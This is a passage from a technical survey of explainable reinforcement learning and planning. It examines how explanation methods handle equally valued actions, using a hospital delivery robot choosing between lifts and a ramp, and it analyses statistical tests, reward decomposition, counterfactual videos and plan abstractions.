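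To compare lift 1 with the corridor, the designers can send the robot along each route many times and have it follow the same policy afterwards. These should be new runs, because the route with the highest estimate after training may rank first partly by luck. Suppose lift 1 scores 0.2 points more on average, and individual scores on each route have a standard deviation of 1.5.

With 100 runs per route, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.21. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.15 to 0.55. With 400 runs per route, it narrows to about 0.03 to 0.37.

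An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin in either direction. With a margin of 0.5 and the usual 5% error rate, two actions pass if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Compared with lift 1 | Runs per route | Lift 1's estimated advantage | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service corridor | 100 | 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.55 | Equivalence not shown |
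| Service corridor | 400 | 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.37 | Equivalent within 0.5 |
| Outdoor path | 100 | 4 | 3.65 to 4.35 | Lift 1 is better |

After 100 runs, an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between lift 1 and the corridor. It would be wrong to treat this result as a tie, because the difference could still be more than half a point. A program that did so would also find more ties the less data it had. With ten runs per route, even an estimated difference of a full point wouldn't be significant at the 10% level.

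After 400 runs, the interval excludes zero, so lift 1 is probably slightly better. The interval also lies within the margin, so the advantage is too small to matter. If the estimates stayed at 0.2 and 1.5, about 136 runs per route would be enough to show equivalence.

Actions offered as a set aren't always equally good, because some systems offer sets for other reasons. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) propose offering several medical treatments when their outcomes are statistically indistinguishable or treatment has no effect. A large set could then mean that the treatments work equally well or that there is too little evidence to tell them apart. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that adds a small random boost to the score of every action except the best, then offers the actions that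 score within a fixed distance of the best, so an action can enter the set by chance.

### Learning which actions have the same effects

Even when an equivalence test works, it can't distinguish the choice between the two lifts from the choice between the lift and the ramp, because the actions in each pair have equal values. Other methods learn whether actions lead to the same states. Researchers mostly developed these methods to help agents explore, since an agent wastes time if it tries many actions that do the same thing.

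*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses an *inverse model*, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. If the robot is at the pharmacy and then upstairs eight minutes later with two fewer units of charge, the model can't determine which lift the robot took. If the robot arrives after six minutes with four fewer units, the model can identify that it took the ramp.

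Baram and colleagues prove that this works exactly when every action has one certain result and the agent sometimes tries every action. Under these conditions, two actions lead to the same state if and only if the inverse model gives both a nonzero probability for that state. An inverse model is usually easier to learn than a model that predicts the whole next state, because there are far fewer actions than states.

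They tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, with the goal at the far left and many copies of the action "right". As the number of copies grew, a standard learning agent stayed near its starting point and failed to reach the goal, while an agent that allowed for redundant actions reached it.

One of their algorithms copies each experience, with the same reward, to all the actions that the inverse model classifies as equivalent. A ride in lift 1 would also update the value of lift 2. This speeds up learning, but the similar values of the two lifts are no longer independent evidence of a tie. The copying would also hide a difference in immediate reward between two actions that lead to the same state, so the software should compare those rewards too.

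With uncertain results, two actions can sometimes lead to the same state and still have different probabilities of doing so. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, therefore compare whole probability distributions. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

M(s, a₁, a₂) = D_KL(P(s′ | s, a₁) ‖ P(s′ | s, a₂)).

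They estimate M with an inverse model too. Suppose the robot explores by choosing each of its five routes with probability 0.2. After a ride in lift 1, the inverse model gives each lift a probability of 0.5, which is 2.5 times the original. The ratio is the same for both lifts, so the logarithms cancel and M is zero for the two lifts. The ramp's probability falls almost to zero, so M is large for lift 1 and the ramp.

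The program groups actions for which M is below a threshold ε and keeps one from each group. The groups depend on the state. In one test environment, for example, "pick up" does nothing unless an object is in front of the agent, so elsewhere it has the same effect as waiting. The program learns the groups without rewards, and Zhong and colleagues successfully reused them for new goals in the same mazes. In the four-room task with up to 32 copies of the action "right", the learned measure between copies was zero.

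Zhong and colleagues prove that merging a group changes the policy's value by at most γ r_max √(2ε)/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward per step. They recommend setting ε between 0.05 and 0.5, a range that performed well in their tests. But with γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 28, although no policy can have a value above 10. The recommended settings are therefore useful for training but don't guarantee that merged actions are nearly tied. The bound guarantees a loss below 0.5 only if ε is about 0.000015 or smaller.

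#### Bisimulation

The divergence takes no account of how far apart two results are. If two rides have certain results, arriving a second late makes them as different as arriving an hour late. *Bisimulation* compares states by the rewards and transitions that follow from them, and bisimulation metrics turn this into a distance. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives a version that compares pairs of states and actions:

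d((s, a), (s′, a′)) = |r(s, a) − r(s′, a′)| + γW(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a′)).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other, where moving probability between similar states takes little effort. The similarity of the states comes from the same formula, applied repeatedly until the distances stop changing.

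*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the standard result that the optimal values of two states differ by no more than the bisimulation distance between them. States with equal values can still be far apart, because their futures can be very different.

Two actions with a distance of zero can still have different effects. The robot loses 10 points whether it takes the lift or the ramp. If the time and battery charge on arrival don't affect later rewards or the robot's later options, bisimulation treats the two arrivals upstairs as equivalent, and the distance between the actions is zero. Before telling the nurse that two routes have the same effects, the software must also compare the recorded times and battery charges.

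Bisimulation can help with the naming problem from planning, where one ride leaves lift 1 upstairs and the other leaves lift 2 there. Rosas uses a distance between states that matches each action with the most similar action in the other state, whatever its name. "Take lift 1" in one state can therefore match "take lift 2" in the other.

Rosas's learning method starts with coarse groups of states and actions. It refines them once the remaining learning error is smaller than the error caused by the grouping. He has tested it only on small problems whose values fit in a table. The method may later separate two actions that share a coarse group, so an explanation program shouldn't report them as tied just because they are grouped together.

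Some recent agents merge actions by fixed rules instead. *WebOperator* (2025), a system that operates websites, merges identical proposed actions, as well as actions that enter the same text in a field after normalisation. It can then add their scores. In the paper's example, two equivalent actions score 0.4 each and a third scores 0.5. Merging gives the pair a score of 0.8, so the agent chooses the merged action. An explanation of that choice would have to mention the merging, because each of the two actions alone scored lower than the third.

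### False ties

A false tie exists only because of how the agent represents or scores its actions.

A short planning horizon is one reason an agent may score different actions equally. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies agents that choose scientific experiments. To learn a hidden fact, an agent can either take a cheap but unreliable measurement or build an instrument in several stages and then measure the fact exactly. The paper's indistinguishability lemma covers planners that rank actions only by their cost and the information they can yield within d steps. If the instrument needs more than d stages, such a planner gives the first stage the same score as an action that costs the same and does nothing. For example, if d = 2 and the instrument needs three stages, the exact measurement comes at step four, which is beyond the planner's horizon.

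A hospital robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose lift 1 stops beside a charging dock that the robot will need three deliveries later. A planner that looks only one delivery ahead may score the lifts equally. The designers can repeat the comparison with a longer horizon, but the lemma holds for every fixed d, so unless the new horizon reaches the end of the task, a difference can still lie beyond it.

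The lemma doesn't apply to Q-learning in general, because Q-learning passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Discounting can still make a late difference negligible. With γ = 0.9, an advantage of 10 points that arrives 50 steps later adds only about 0.05 points to the earlier action's value, well within a half-point margin.

A missing state feature can also produce a false tie. Suppose lift 2 takes five minutes when no beds are waiting and eleven when they are, and each happens half the time. If the robot's state doesn't record waiting beds, the robot learns an average of eight minutes and a value of 10, the same as lift 1. But lift 2 is three points better when no beds are waiting and three points worse when they are. More runs won't reveal this difference, because they only make the average more precise. The designers would have to record whether beds were waiting and compare the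 lifts separately in each case.

Even a complete state doesn't help if the objective leaves something out. The robot may record that the ramp passes patients' bedrooms, but if noise carries no penalty, its values won't reflect the disturbance. Tang and colleagues expect the same problem in medicine. Survival is a clear reward and easy to measure, but two doses with similar survival rates can have very different side effects. Tang and colleagues offer doctors a set of treatments so that the doctors can take such differences into account. For the same reason, the robot should say that the routes are equal "in time and energy" rather than simply "equal".

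### Why an important state can hide a tie

Some explanation programs summarise an agent's behaviour by showing a user a few important states. One measure of a state's importance is the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions. A large gap means that the worst action is expected to earn much less reward than the best, but it doesn't show how many good actions there are.

Compare the pharmacy with a junction where the robot has only two options, worth 10 and 8.

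| Measure | Pharmacy | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Best value minus worst | 4 | 2 |
| Best value minus second-highest, counting ties | 0 | 2 |
| Actions within 5% of the best | 4 | 1 |

The pharmacy is more important by the first measure, so the summary would show the robot taking lift 1 there. A nurse might conclude that the robot needs lift 1, although its only serious mistake would be to take the outdoor path. The second measure reflects the tie but gives the pharmacy no importance, so a summary based on it might never show the nurse that the outdoor path is a bad choice.

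The program can avoid both problems by using the first measure to select states and then marking every action within the margin. At the pharmacy, the summary would show four acceptable routes and one to avoid.

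## Comparing the outcomes behind equal values

Lift 1, lift 2 and the ramp all score 10, but the score doesn't show whether the robot would reach the ward at the same time and with the same charge by each route. To answer the nurse, the software has to work out the outcomes behind the score, or record them while the robot learns.

### Two futures with the same value

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent starts in state s₀ and makes two moves, choosing action a₀ or a₁ each time. The first move gives no reward and takes the agent to s₁ or s₂. The second gives a reward of 1 or 2, depending on the state.

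| First action | Next state | Reward for then taking a₀ | Reward for then taking a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| a₁ | s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The best second move earns 2 in either state, so both first actions have a Q-value of 2. One of the best plans passes through s₁ and the other through s₂, but nobody can tell from the Q-values alone which state the agent will pass through.

Yau and colleagues argue in their Theorem 1 that, once an agent's training is over, no one can reconstruct the future it expects if the problem has several optimal policies. The example supports only the narrower claim that the value alone is not enough to reconstruct that future.

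A robot that can choose only between the two lifts is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It has several optimal policies, but they all lead to the same future states, so there is no doubt about the outcome.

A known model also removes much of the ambiguity. In the example, a programmer who knows that a₀ leads to s₁ can look up the Q-values there, which are 2 and 1, and predict that the agent will choose a₀ again. If later states also have ties, the programmer needs the agent's rule for breaking them. With a model and a fixed policy, the program can simulate what follows each action.

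Yau and colleagues discuss simulation, but they want to explain the experience from which the agent learned its values. If lift 1 was slow during training and the hospital has since repaired it, a simulation shows the faster ride, while the learned value still reflects the earlier, slow rides. Their argument does rule out explanation programs that predict an agent's future from the behaviour of other agents with similar Q-values.

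### Recording expected visits during training

Their remedy is to learn a second table, which they call a belief map, alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The program updates the two tables together:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

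Here α is the step size, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere. The second rule is the same as the first, except that this table, which records a visit, replaces the reward.

After training in the example, with γ = 1, the maps for the two first actions are as follows.

| State and action | Reward | Expected visits if the agent starts with a₀ | Expected visits if it starts with a₁ |
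|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, a₀ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s₀, a₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s₁, a₀ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| s₁, a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂, a₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂, a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Visits times rewards, added up | | 2 | 2 |

Each map reproduces the value 2, but from different visits. Yau and colleagues prove that the map reproduces the Q-value throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the present state and action. The proof is by induction. Multiplying the second update rule by the rewards gives the first, so if the tables agree before an update, they agree after it.

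For example, suppose the step size is one half and the agent takes a₀ twice in each of its first two attempts. The Q-value of a₀ at the start is then 0.5. The map for that action contains 0.25 expected visits to the pair (s₁, a₀), which is worth 2, so it gives the same value, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The researchers also tried the method on a standard test problem in which a taxi drives around obstacles to pick up a passenger and drop them off. In one state, they compared the maps for the best and second-best actions and found two equally good routes. A user would need this kind of comparison for the lift and the ramp, but the researchers present it as an illustration and didn't test whether it helps people.

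The maps for the two lifts differ in one entry even though the effects are identical, because one records "take lift 1" and the other "take lift 2". The program should therefore compare only the visits that come after the current action. A later tie can still produce a misleading difference. Suppose the ward has two equally good doors, and small changes in the Q-values change which door the robot prefers at different stages of training. The map for lift 1 might then contain mostly visits to one door and the map for lift 2 mostly visits to the other, although both lifts give the robot the same choice of doors.

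Belief maps also take up a lot of memory. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs, so a complete set of maps has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. A neural network can approximate the maps, but the proof no longer applies because networks start with random values. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to draw.

Other researchers divide an action's future by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by when it arrives, and notes that no one has shown that splitting it by state works in complex environments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains single actions by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow. If rewards were recorded minute by minute,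 such a method would show the delivery reward arriving after six minutes by the ramp and after eight by either lift.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A shorter comparison is possible if the program keeps the different kinds of reward apart. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The robot would have one each for delivery, time and energy, and the three would add up to its ordinary Q-value. To compare actions a₁ and a₂, the program subtracts one from the other for each type c:

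Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

| Type of reward | Lift 1 | Lift 2 | Ramp | Lift 2 minus lift 1 | Ramp minus lift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | −8 | −8 | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Energy | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In any tie, the differences add up to zero, either because they are all zero, as for the two lifts, or because advantages and disadvantages cancel out, as for the ramp. The last column shows the trade-off the nurse needs to hear about.

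Actions with identical effects give zeros throughout, but so can actions with different effects. Suppose the ward's two doors are equally quick and one is next to a patient's bed. If the objective doesn't penalize noise, every difference between the doors is zero, although the robot's model records which door it uses. To detect that the effects differ, the program would also have to compare the states, for instance with belief maps.

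#### Why the shortest explanation fails in a tie

Some objectives have ten or more types of reward, which would make a full list of differences hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The program adds up the sizes of the chosen action's disadvantages to get a total, d. It then looks for the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d.

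*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives figures from a trained game-playing agent. The action "left" scored 0.396 higher than "left and fire" on one type of reward and 0.047 lower on the other. The advantage of 0.396 is larger than the disadvantage d of 0.047, so that advantage alone is a sufficient explanation of why "left" scored higher overall.

No such set exists in a tie. The differences add up to zero, so the advantages together equal d, and no selection of them can exceed it. For example, lift 1 has an advantage of 2 over the ramp in energy and a disadvantage of 2 in time, so its advantage only equals d. For the two lifts, d is zero and there are no advantages to select.

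The method's definition assumes that the chosen action has a higher value, so it isn't meant for ties. Software that applies it to a tie anyway could give a false answer. Juozapaitis and colleagues interpret an empty explanation as a sign that the chosen action is better in every respect, so a program that returned an empty set whenever its search failed would wrongly indicate that lift 1 is better than lift 2 in every respect.

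Learned values cause a different problem because they are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the robot has learned that lift 1's energy advantage over the ramp is 2.03 and its time disadvantage is 1.99. Energy counts as a sufficient explanation, so the program reports that the robot took lift 1 to save energy. After a few more trips, the ramp could have the slightly higher value, and the program would give time as the reason. The program should check whether the total difference is within the margin before it generates an explanation.

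#### Values that describe no real trip

The separate values must all describe the same future. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each value as if the agent would from then on pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent in a small grid world, where it stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. HRA had calculated the agent's value for gold as if it would later collect the gold elsewhere, and its value for treasure as if it would come back for the treasure.

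The hospital robot would make the same mistake at a dock beside the pharmacy, before choosing a route. HRA would combine the ramp's time penalty (−6) with a lift's energy penalty (−2). After adding 20 for the delivery, it would value the trip at 12, which no route achieves.

To avoid this, Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the next action with the highest total value, then use that action to update the value for every reward type. They prove that each of these values converges to the correct one under the optimal policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the separation of rewards to actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and estimates of its value together.

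The proof refers to "the" optimal policy, but in a tie there are several. Their total values are equal, but the components can differ. From the dock, the best trip has penalties of −8 and −2 by lift, or −6 and −4 by ramp. If the robot's preference switches back and forth during training, the separate values at the dock could stay near −7 and −3. These add up to the correct total but match none of the tied routes. The comparison at the pharmacy door avoids this problem because taking the lift or the ramp determines the route.

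### Stating the trade-off

The table of differences still has to become a sentence. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generate such sentences for planners whose objective is a weighted sum of costs. For each kind of cost, their program looks for an alternative plan that would reduce it. It only considers plans that no other plan matches or beats on every cost. It then fills in a template, which for the ramp would give roughly this:

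"I could arrive two minutes sooner by taking the ramp, but I would use two more units of energy. I decided not to take it because the time saved is not worth the extra energy."

The first two sentences are true. The third is false, because in a tie the time saved is worth exactly as much as the extra energy. It would be correct if it stated that the robot's objective gives the two equal weight. The reason for the choice belongs in a separate sentence about the tie-breaker.

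The template would never mention lift 2, since an alternative has to reduce at least one cost. The program might not mention the ramp either, because it requires a minimum improvement in one cost and then mainly minimises the others. If the minimum is one minute, both the service corridor (7 minutes, 3.2 units) and the ramp (6 minutes, 4 units) qualify, and the program selects the corridor because it uses less energy. The nurse would then learn about a slightly worse route instead of the tied one. With a minimum of two minutes, only the ramp qualifies. Sukkerd and colleagues recommend a larger minimum because plans with very similar results don't help people understand a trade-off. They also suggest taking the minimum from the user's question.

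#### Does it help people to see the trade-off?

In their user study, participants received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether a robot's proposed route through a building was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different prices. Everyone saw the route and its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness (how much it disturbed people). One group also saw one to three alternative routes with the template's explanation.

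The researchers recruited 106 people and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. The remaining 99 gave three answers each. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12) and raised participants' confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Sukkerd and colleagues also say this result means people were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probability. Under their statistical model, a typical participant's chance of answering a typical question correctly rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot used the participant's prices, and from about 44% to 75% when it used different ones.

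The second result is more relevant to the lift and the ramp, because the nurse may value time and energy differently from the robot. The study suggests that seeing alternatives would help her notice the difference. It didn't include ties as a separate case. It also tested the explanation as a whole, so we can't tell whether people benefited from the "not worth" sentence or from seeing the other routes.

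#### Changing the weights

A program that can't separate the rewards can still test whether a tie depends on a trade-off by changing one penalty at a time and recalculating the total penalty for each tied route. At 1.1 points per minute, for example, the total is 10.8 for each lift and 10.6 for the ramp.

If m is the penalty per minute and e the penalty per unit of energy, the total penalty for the lift exceeds that for the ramp by (8m + 2e) − (6m + 4e) = 2m − 2e. The lift and the ramp tie only when m and e are equal, whereas the two lifts tie for any values of m and e.

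The program has to compare the effects of the tied routes directly, because changing a penalty and finding the new best route doesn't show whether those effects differ. If the penalty for energy rises, the planner returns lift 1 again, as it would if the ramp had identical effects.

Like reward decomposition, the weight test can't detect differences that the objective ignores. The ward's two doors would stay tied at every weight, because no penalty applies to what distinguishes them. If changing a weight breaks a tie, the outcomes differ, but if the tie holds at every weight, they may be identical or may differ in ways the test can't detect.

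### Simulating both choices

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, simulate the agent's policy and an alternative policy based on the user's question. If no model of the environment is available, their program learns one. It then translates the simulated states and actions into concepts and outcomes that a person can understand, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap", and compares the two lists.

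The two lifts have the same lists, so the comparison correctly finds no differences. The program needs a separate sentence for this case, because a template that lists differences would have nothing to fill in.

Whether the program finds a difference between the ramp and the lift depends on the concepts it uses. Suppose the robot starts with ten units of charge, and the concepts are "arrives within seven minutes" and "arrives with more than seven units of charge". The ramp satisfies only the first and the lift only the second. With looser limits of ten minutes and five units, both routes satisfy both concepts, and the program finds no difference. The outcomes may still differ in ways that the concepts are too coarse to capture.

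van der Waa and colleagues offer two ways of listing differences. The first gives the consequences of the chosen policy that the alternative lacks, so the nurse would hear that lift 1 saves charge but not that the ramp saves time. The second gives the consequences that are unique to either policy. In a tie, the program should use the second, because the first makes an even trade-off look like an advantage.

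#### When the program simulates the wrong alternative

The method can also fail before it compares anything. To make the simulated agent follow the user's suggestion, the program gives the suggested action a_f a bonus over the agent's own action a_t:

R_I(s, a_f) = (λ_f/λ) w [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] (1 + ε).

Here R is the immediate reward, the λs are discount factors, w shrinks the bonus in states far from the present one, and ε adjusts its strength. If the two immediate rewards are equal, the bonus is zero. The robot loses 10 points whether it takes the lift or the ramp, so asking about the ramp doesn't change what the simulated robot does. It takes lift 1 again, so the program compares lift 1 with itself and wrongly reports that the ramp would have the same consequences.

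As printed, the formula also gives a negative bonus to an action with a lower immediate reward, which would discourage the action the user asked about. The sign may be a mistake, but reversing it wouldn't help in a tie, because the bonus would still be zero. It is safer to force the robot to take the ramp at the pharmacy and let it follow its usual policy afterwards.

In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for a simple navigation task. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole policy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the best action was usually obvious. Ties are harder for the user because no single action is best. The study didn't test what people understood from the explanations.

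#### Showing the outcomes on video

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), Amitai, Septon and Amir present COViz, a program that makes the agent take the alternative action once and then follow its policy for a few more steps. The user watches a video in which the chosen and alternative paths start at the same point and move apart.

The video would show the robot going through different lift doors and arriving upstairs at the same moment, which makes the tie between the two lifts easy to see. For the ramp, it would show the robot arriving earlier, but not the extra energy used unless the display included the battery level.

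COViz normally uses the agent's second-best action as the alternative. In a three-way tie, list order or a tiny error in the learned values might determine which action counts as second-best. The nurse could then ask about the ramp and see lift 2 instead. Amitai and colleagues mention a future extension that would let the user choose the alternative.

Two similar paths don't prove a tie. On the study's simulated motorway, the agent could often undo a single unusual action and return to its original course. Likewise, if the program makes the robot drive one metre towards the ramp, the robot may turn round and take lift 1. The video would then show nearly the same trip twice. To show the ramp route, the program would have to force the robot to follow all of it.

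COViz can also select important states for a summary of the agent's behaviour. It measures a state's importance as |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|, the difference in value between the states where the two paths end. This measure ignores rewards the agent collects on the way. Once the robot is upstairs, the delivery is still worth 20 whichever route it took, so the measure is also zero for the outdoor path, even though that trip is 4 points worse. If both videos stop after six minutes, the ramp and the lift get different values, because the robot in the lift still has part of its journey ahead. The score alone therefore can't show whether two actions are equally good.

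Amitai and colleagues tested the videos with and without bars showing the separate rewards. Participants watched three driving agents and had to work out which of two rewards each agent valued more, such as high speed or changing lanes. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study (115 people, one method each) | Second study (49 people, all three methods) |
|---|---|---|
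| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either method alone, and the videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their scores with it, but this doesn't apply to the first study. Amitai and colleagues describe each separate method as better than guessing. But if every question had two possible answers, guessing would score 0.50, and only the combination scored higher.

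The result fits the case of the lift and the ramp, where the video shows what happens and the bars show how the objective scores it. But many participants disliked having both. In the second study, 28 of the 49 ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last, and one participant called it "too confusing". An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), combined reward bars with a display that highlighted the parts of the screen that mattered to the agent. According to Amitai and colleagues, only the two displays together gave a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

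### Following chains of causes

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an action by tracing its effects through a causal graph. The designers draw the graph, and the program learns the strength of each link during training. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots lets the agent train more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings.

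To answer a question of the form "why not B?", the program applies the difference condition by comparing the causal chains of the chosen action and B and keeping only the variables whose values differ. It then fills in a template that begins "Because it is more desirable to do action" and continues with the chosen action, the variables that differ, and the goal.

No variable differs between the two lifts. The template would give the nurse the explanation that taking lift 1 is more desirable because the goal is to deliver the medicine. But lift 1 is not more desirable, and the goal applies equally to lift 2. Comparing lift 1 with the ramp, the program would find differences in time and charge. It could truthfully report that lift 1 saves charge, but it would still be false to call lift 1 "more desirable".

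The program also finds the conditions under which the agent would have chosen B and contrasts them with the actual ones. In the StarCraft example, the agent would have built barracks if it had had three supply depots instead of one. In a tie, B is already one of the best actions, so the agent could choose it without any change in conditions.

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations with 120 people, who watched an agent play StarCraft II and then predicted its next actions. People given causal explanations scored an average of 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.53 for people given no explanations. Differences in trust were not statistically significant. Prediction is a poor test of understanding when two actions are equally good, because someone who knows they are equal can still predict the wrong one.

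A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the learned links describe the environment rather than the agent's policy. They therefore explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it, so they cannot explain a choice between equally good actions.

The follow-up therefore adds a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent from records of its states and actions. The program takes its reasons from the tests along the path to the chosen action, and it also mentions a later action that the present one makes possible. In a study with 90 people, these new explanations helped most in a task where participants had to cooperate with the agent. Participants answered 81% of questions correctly with the new explanations, compared with 50% with the earlier causal ones. The difference was not significant in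 the other two tasks.

This kind of tree can't show that the two lifts have the same outcome. If the robot always takes the first lift in its list, lift 2 never appears in the records, and the tree has no branch for it. If the robot sometimes takes the ramp at random, the tree may separate the ramp from lift 1 by something that happened to coincide with the choice, such as a low battery. The nurse would then hear that the robot took lift 1 because its battery was low, although the battery didn't influence the choice.

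## What plan explanations return when the alternative is just as good

Most programs that explain plans are designed for cases where the alternative is worse or impossible. When the alternative is equally good, some return nothing, and others return a cause for a difference that doesn't exist.

### Removing features until the costs match

If the robot's software forces the alternative into the plan and plans again, it can show that one plan is worse than the other, but not why. Krarup, Coles and colleagues look for the cause in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024) by removing features of the planning problem until both plans are equally good.

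In their example, a driver has to take meat to one address and cereals to another. The depot is 20 minutes from the meat's address and 10 from the cereals', and the two addresses are 15 minutes apart. The meat spoils after 22 minutes unless it is refrigerated. The planner uses a refrigerated truck, delivers the cereals first and finishes in 25 minutes. A user asks why it didn't use the ordinary truck. That truck would have to deliver the meat first, so the deliveries would take 35 minutes.

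The program then removes the event that spoils the meat and plans again for both trucks. The ordinary truck can now deliver the cereals first, so both plans take 25 minutes. The program therefore reports spoilage as the cause of the ten-minute difference.

The researchers call such a removal an *abstraction*. It must keep every plan that worked before, and it may allow new ones. Their program can delete a fact from the whole model, drop a precondition, let an action take any length of time, or let a timed event happen at any moment. It tries each removal on its own, then tries combinations, and stops when the two costs differ by less than a set bound.

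Even when there is a real difference, several different removals can each eliminate it. In the truck problem, the program tried 585 combinations. 489 of them brought the costs within the bound, and eight tied for best. The first deleted the fact that records which truck the food is in. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and keep the meat fresh while the ordinary truck delivered it. This makes the costs equal, but a user would learn much more from hearing about spoilage.

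#### Two measures of a good removal

*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) scores each removal in two ways. Let π be the original plan and πᶜ the plan that follows the user's suggestion. After removal α, the planner finds new versions of both plans, π_α and πᶜ_α. M is the cost of a plan, and D is the absolute difference between two costs.

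Convergence = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

Perturbation = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

Convergence is the share of the original difference that the removal eliminates. Perturbation is the relative change in the cost of the original plan, which should be small because the user asked about the problem as it is. For spoilage, convergence is 1 − 0/10 = 1 and perturbation is 0/25 = 0, the best possible scores. If the program let every drive take any length of time, both plans would take almost no time. Convergence and perturbation would then both be close to 1, so the program would rank spoilage higher.

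Convergence is undefined for a tie because its formula divides by D(π, πᶜ), which is then zero. Lift 1 and lift 2 both have a cost of 10, so there is no difference in cost for a removal to eliminate.

#### Running the search on a tie

The 2024 algorithm, as printed, removes the first feature on its list before it compares any costs. Suppose the nurse asks about lift 2, and the first feature is the rule that the robot must load the medicine before it sets off. Without this rule, the two lifts still cost the same, so the program would stop and report the rule as the cause of a difference in cost. But there was no difference, and the rule applies to both lifts.

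Krarup and colleagues also describe a version that keeps searching for the removal that changes the original plan's cost least. This doesn't help in a tie, because removing a feature that doesn't affect the cost ranks best.

The ramp produces a more believable mistake. Suppose the designers extend the program so it can remove the penalty for either time or energy.

| Penalty removed | Cheapest plan | Cheapest plan that uses the ramp | Difference |
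|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (lift or ramp) | 10 | 0 |
| Time | 2 (lift) | 4 | 2 |
| Energy | 6 (ramp) | 6 | 0 |

With a bound of one point, the program would reject time and accept energy as the cause. It would tell the nurse that the robot didn't take the ramp because the ramp uses more energy, but not that the ramp saves two minutes. The costs in the last row match only because the ramp has the lowest cost once energy is not counted, so the program is comparing the ramp with itself.

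To avoid both errors, the program should compare the original costs first and stop if they match. This is consistent with a rule in the 2026 paper, where Krarup and colleagues argue that the search should never examine a set of removals if some smaller part of it already makes the costs equal. In a tie, the costs are equal before anything is removed, so a strict reading of the rule excludes every removal. The search would then return an empty result, and the robot would need a separate sentence to tell the nurse that the costs were equal from the start.

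#### How people explain a difference in cost

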